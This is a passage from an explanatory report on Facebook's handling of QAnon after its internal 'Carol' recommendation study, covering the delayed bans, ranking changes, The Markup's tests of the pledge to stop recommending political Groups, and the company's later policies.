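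Three months may also be too short. Facebook's integrity staff traced 14 years of activity by two popular users who had gradually become conspiracy theorists, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Facebook Papers*. Facebook removed one of them in November 2020 after he livestreamed QAnon and election conspiracy theories to nearly 40,000 followers.

An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) suggests another reason why turning off a ranking system may have little effect. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that moving users from a chronological to an algorithmic feed shifted some of their political opinions to the right, but that moving users the other way did not reverse the shift. Users kept following the new accounts they had followed while the algorithm was on. Facebook's suggestions could have had a similarly lasting effect, since a Group Carol joined would keep supplying posts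 however Facebook ordered her feed.

Ranking can also change what people choose to post, which experiments on individual users would miss. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what everyone has available to read. A sign of this appeared in April 2019, before the Carol study, when European political parties complained to Facebook that its 2018 ranking change was pushing them towards provocative posts and extreme policies. One Polish party said the share of its social media team's posts that were negative had risen from half to 80%.

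## What Facebook did before and after the leak

Facebook adopted its first policy on QAnon on 19 August 2020, 13 months after the researcher reported on Carol's account, and banned the movement's Pages and Groups outright that October. When the study became public a year later, the company said the research had helped inform the ban. That may be true, but the dates and the researcher's farewell note suggest that her findings did little to speed it up.

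### The 13 months before the first policy

Facebook had other warnings besides the study. The FBI labelled QAnon a domestic terrorist threat in August 2019, the month after the report, according to Wagner (2020). Reddit had begun banning QAnon communities in 2018 and had since largely kept the movement off its site, according to MPR News' *Facebook broadens measures against QAnon, will remove groups* (2020).

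In August 2020, shortly before the first policy, a Facebook employee gave reporters the preliminary results of an internal investigation. The investigation had found thousands of Groups and Pages supporting QAnon, with millions of members and followers, according to NBC News' *QAnon groups have millions of members on Facebook, documents show*. Facebook could have measured the movement's size at any time, but outsiders could not have, because most of the Groups were private.

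In an internal report that Vice quotes from Haugen's SEC complaint, Facebook staff later wrote that the company had "often taken minimal action initially". They blamed its policies and products, which made it hard to design new measures, get them approved and introduce them quickly. In March 2021, according to Mac and Frenkel, another group of employees called this "the pattern": Facebook had taken "limited or no action" against QAnon, and later against the movement claiming election fraud, and had removed their content only once it had gained a following.

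### The QAnon rules of August and October 2020

Under the August policy, Facebook removed QAnon Pages, Groups and Instagram accounts that discussed potential violence. It left the others up but stopped recommending them and ranked their posts lower. The company announced that it had removed more than 790 QAnon Groups and left another 1,950 up with restrictions.

On 6 October 2020, Facebook extended the ban to all Pages, Groups and Instagram accounts representing QAnon, whether or not they mentioned violence. Fortune (2020) reported that individual users could still post about the theory, because the aim was to stop followers from congregating. Facebook also said a specialist team would search for QAnon content instead of just waiting for users to report it.

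Facebook said it widened the ban because QAnon Groups had spread misinformation about wildfires in the western United States, and because it had seen supporters "build an audience with one message and then quickly pivot to another", as Wagner quotes it. A rule based on what a Group was currently posting was poorly suited to a movement that changed its message so quickly.

A year later, Facebook told CBS News that it had taken down "tens of thousands" of QAnon Pages, Groups and accounts. That figure doesn't show how many QAnon followers stayed on Facebook and met in Groups with more innocent names.

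### The researcher's farewell note

The researcher who created Carol left Facebook in August 2020. Mac and Frenkel report that in her exit note she accused the company of "knowingly exposing users to risks of integrity harms" and gave its slowness to act on QAnon as a reason for leaving.

The note seems to date from August 2020, although Vice dates it to late 2020. CBS News describes an August resignation letter with matching phrases, and Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Facebook staffers fault own products* dates its "for over a year" remark to an employee's final day that month. The researcher also wrote that Facebook had hesitated to ban or filter groups like QAnon "until just last week", which would be the policy of 19 August.

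She credited the Recommendations Integrity team with "impressive strides in cleaning up our recs". But she said she had seen "key decision-makers" above such teams stifle or restrict promising measures backed by strong research, often because they feared how the public and policy stakeholders would respond. She wrote that Facebook had acted "only after things had spiraled into a dire state".

Her resignation letter gives one side of a dispute, and the published passages do not name the measures she had in mind. Facebook responded to the leaked criticisms by saying that projects go through rigorous reviews and debates. Still, she knew the subject as well as anyone at the company, and her praise for the recommendations team makes the letter read less like a general complaint.

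### Group invitations and "Angry" reactions

In October 2020, before the presidential election, Facebook limited each user to 100 Group invitations a day. The QAnon supporter who sent 377,000 invitations in under five months averaged more than 2,500 a day. Under the limit, that person could have sent only about 15,000 in the same period.

Facebook later withdrew the limit because it had caused "significant regression on Group growth", according to the internal report that Vice quotes. Leaked documents rarely state so directly that the company dropped a safeguard because it reduced growth. Mac and Frenkel report that Facebook had begun to monitor the number of invitations more closely by October 2021.

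The second change was to the points News Feed gave to emoji reactions. Facebook had considered lowering them in 2019 but dropped the proposal at the last moment, according to The Hill's *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*. It cut "Angry" from five points to 1.5 in early 2020 and to zero that September, CBS News reports. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* criticises coverage for implying that Facebook had singled out anger for promotion, when "Love" had earned just as many points.

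Facebook delayed cutting the weight of the "Angry" reaction to zero. Once it made the change, users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before, according to Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post investigation.

The earlier example of the church picnic and the school board shows the limits of the change. With "Angry" at zero, "Love" at 1.5 and the other weights unchanged, the picnic photo would score 104 points and the school board post 270. The school board post would still have about 2.6 times the photo's score, almost exactly the same ratio as before, because most of its points come from comments.

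Facebook's method of demoting bad posts had a similar weakness. It could halve a post's score, but a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of a feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

### The promise to stop recommending political Groups

In October 2020, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told Congress under oath that the company had stopped recommending Groups about politics and social issues, a claim that outsiders could check. Facebook repeated the claim on 11 January 2021, days after the attack on the Capitol. If this policy had applied in 2019, it would have removed much of what Facebook suggested to Carol, whose "Groups You Should Join" had filled up with political Groups.

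The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested the promise with a national panel of Facebook users who were paid to share data from their feeds automatically. *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) reported the first results. Twelve of the 100 Groups that Facebook recommended most often to more than 1,900 panellists were political.

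Trump voters received the most recommendations for political Groups. These made up almost a quarter of the 100 Groups recommended to them most often, and half of the top 10. Facebook recommended a Group called "Tucker Carlson Fox News" to 19.9% of Trump voters. The political Group it recommended most often to Biden voters, a fan club for the strategist Steve Schmidt, was shown to 8.1% of them. Some posts in the Groups that Facebook recommended to Trump voters contained conspiracy theories, calls for violence against officials, or travel plans for the rally that preceded the Capitol attack.

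A Facebook team started investigating on the day the article appeared. The Markup's *Leaked Facebook Documents Reveal How Company Failed on Election Promise* (2021) describes two causes that the team found:

- **Stored recommendations.** Facebook updated its list of political Groups in real time, but it kept ready-made recommendations on its servers and users' devices, and in some cases refreshed these only every 24 to 48 hours. A Group could therefore still appear as a suggestion after Facebook had classed it as political.
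- **A seven-day window.** The software judged whether a Group was political from the content that members had posted or viewed in the past week. If a Group supporting a presidential candidate spent a week on Christmas recipes, it could drop off the list and Facebook could recommend it again.

The second cause mattered more. Staff measured a "12% churn" in the list, and this turnover accounted for almost 90% of the times users saw a political Group recommended. Software that also checked a Group's name and stated purpose would have caught "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024", which Facebook had suggested to more than 19% of the Trump voters.

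By 25 January an employee had declared the problem "mitigated", although the team was still looking for its root causes. On 26 January Senator Ed Markey demanded an explanation, according to The Markup's *Lawmaker Questions Facebook on Broken Election-Related Promise* (2021). On 27 January Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook would keep political Groups out of its recommendations for the long term. He said users did not want politics to take over, according to Sonnemaker's *Facebook says it won't promote political groups in the 'long term'* (2021).

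Facebook's suggestions of political Groups almost disappeared at first, then came back. The Markup's *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups* (2021) reports that just under a third of 2,315 panellists received at least one such suggestion between February and June 2021. Two of the suggested Groups disputed Joe Biden's election, and Facebook had already flagged both for troubling content. Another was a militia Group in northern New York with the words "a revolution is on the way" in its description.

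Facebook replied that the Groups The Markup had identified were just 0.2% of all those recommended to the panel, and that it had suggested more than three-quarters of them to only one person. This is compatible with The Markup's figure, because Facebook had recommended more than 460,000 different Groups to the panel, and 0.2% of those is over 900 Groups, enough to reach about 770 people once or twice each. The share of people is a better measure of how many users the failure affected, while Facebook's figure shows that most of those users saw few such suggestions. The Markup had searched for a short list of names and keywords, so it probably missed some political Groups.

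The policy had reduced the number of political Groups among the 100 most recommended from 12 in January to one in this period. But Facebook had promised to stop recommending political Groups, and it needed an outside test to discover that it was still doing so.

### What Facebook said about the study

Facebook's main response to the Carol study came from its spokesman Andy Stone in October 2021. He called it "a study of one hypothetical user" but also a "perfect example" of research that improves Facebook's systems, and said it had "helped inform our decision to remove QAnon from the platform". He told Mac and Frenkel that some of the company's election measures, including the one on political Groups, were still in place. The Groups policy was still in place, but The Markup had found four months earlier that Facebook was not fully enforcing it.

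Stone's point about a single invented user was fair, but Julia Angwin, then The Markup's editor-in-chief, called the response "a bit of a shrug" in the publication's newsletter. She pointed to her newsroom's panel of real users, to whom Facebook had also recommended partisan Groups. The panel undercuts the suggestion that the problem was hypothetical, though it does not show that Facebook was still recommending QAnon.

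Other executives defended the company's record as a whole. In *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, Rosen (2021) listed the QAnon rules and the bans on more than 890 militia-style movements, and held those who broke the law responsible for the Capitol attack. On 25 October, Zuckerberg told investors that the coverage was a "coordinated effort to selectively use leaked documents", according to Vanian (2021), in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg strikes back at media coverage and Apple*.

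CNN asked why Facebook did not release other documents if they would tell a fuller story. The question is fair in Carol's case, because Facebook could have published the whole study or the results of any test in which a conservative user's suggestions stayed harmless.

Some critics also overstated their case. Jonathan Greenblatt, head of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, told CNN that Zuckerberg "was aware and did nothing about it". Facebook had banned QAnon Pages and Groups a year earlier, and nothing published shows that Zuckerberg had read the Carol study.

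Nick Clegg, Facebook's head of global affairs, told staff it was "plainly false" that the company conducted research and then systematically ignored it. In her exit note, the researcher made a different accusation, that managers knew about the research and overruled the people who wanted to act on it.

### Whether the study influenced the QAnon ban

Stone claimed only that the study "helped inform" the ban, which would be true if anyone involved in the decision had read it. The claim has some support, since the August 2020 rule against recommending QAnon Groups addressed the exact problem the researcher had found, and her note shows that a team was already working on recommendations.

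The study alone cannot have made Facebook act, because the company had it for over a year before acting. During that time QAnon grew rapidly and its supporters ran for Congress, which better explains the timing. In October 2020, Facebook cited real-world harm and the movement's changing messages as its reasons. The researcher evidently thought the company's response was inadequate, since she resigned partly over the delay.

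The other changes have even weaker links to the study.

| Change | Date | Likely effect on an account like Carol's | Public link to the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop recommending QAnon Groups and Pages | August 2020 | No explicit QAnon suggestions, if enforced | Facebook's general statement about removing QAnon |
| Ban QAnon Groups and Pages | October 2020 | Their posts would also disappear from her feed | Facebook says the study "helped inform" it |
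| Limit Group invitations | October 2020, later withdrawn | Little, since her suggestions came from Facebook | None known |
| Cut "Angry" to zero points | September 2020 | Fewer bad posts in News Feed, no known effect on suggestions | None known |
| Stop recommending political Groups | By October 2020, with lapses | Far fewer of the Groups she was offered | None known |

### The SEC complaints and Meta's later policies

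Haugen's complaints to the SEC have led to no public enforcement action. Just Security explains that the agency must review whistleblower submissions but can decide whether to investigate, and that it usually keeps its work confidential. In 2021 the agency declined to tell CBS News whether an investigation existed.

An SEC case against Facebook would have been difficult because the agency would have had to show that the company's statements were false in a way that mattered to investors. For a case against Zuckerberg or other top executives, it would also have had to show that they explicitly knew the statements were false, according to The New York Times' *Will the SEC Add to Facebook's Woes?* (2021). The Carol study shows that some employees knew where the recommendations could lead, which is not enough to meet that standard.

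Meta continued to reduce political content for some time after the leak. It had begun testing a News Feed with fewer political posts in February 2021 and extended the tests to more countries that October. In January 2025, Zuckerberg said Meta would again recommend political content on Facebook, Instagram and Threads because people had begun asking for it, and would show more to users who appeared to want it. The company also replaced its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, in which users write and rate corrections. Facebook had used fact-checkers' ratings to limit the reach of false posts, so it lost one of its ways of identifying bad sources.

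That announcement left the QAnon ban in place under Meta's separate rules on dangerous organisations. Meta's Suggested Groups software is supposed to leave out Groups that break those rules. But Meta said its automated systems would concentrate on illegal and severe violations, such as terrorism, and that it would wait for user reports before acting on lesser ones. It did not say which category QAnon was in. The category matters considerably for a private QAnon Group, because only its members could report it.

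It is also unclear whether the pledge on political Groups is still in force. Meta made its announcement about political content in general and did not say whether suggested Groups would change. Even if both policies remain in force, The Markup's tests are a reason not to assume that the software follows them.
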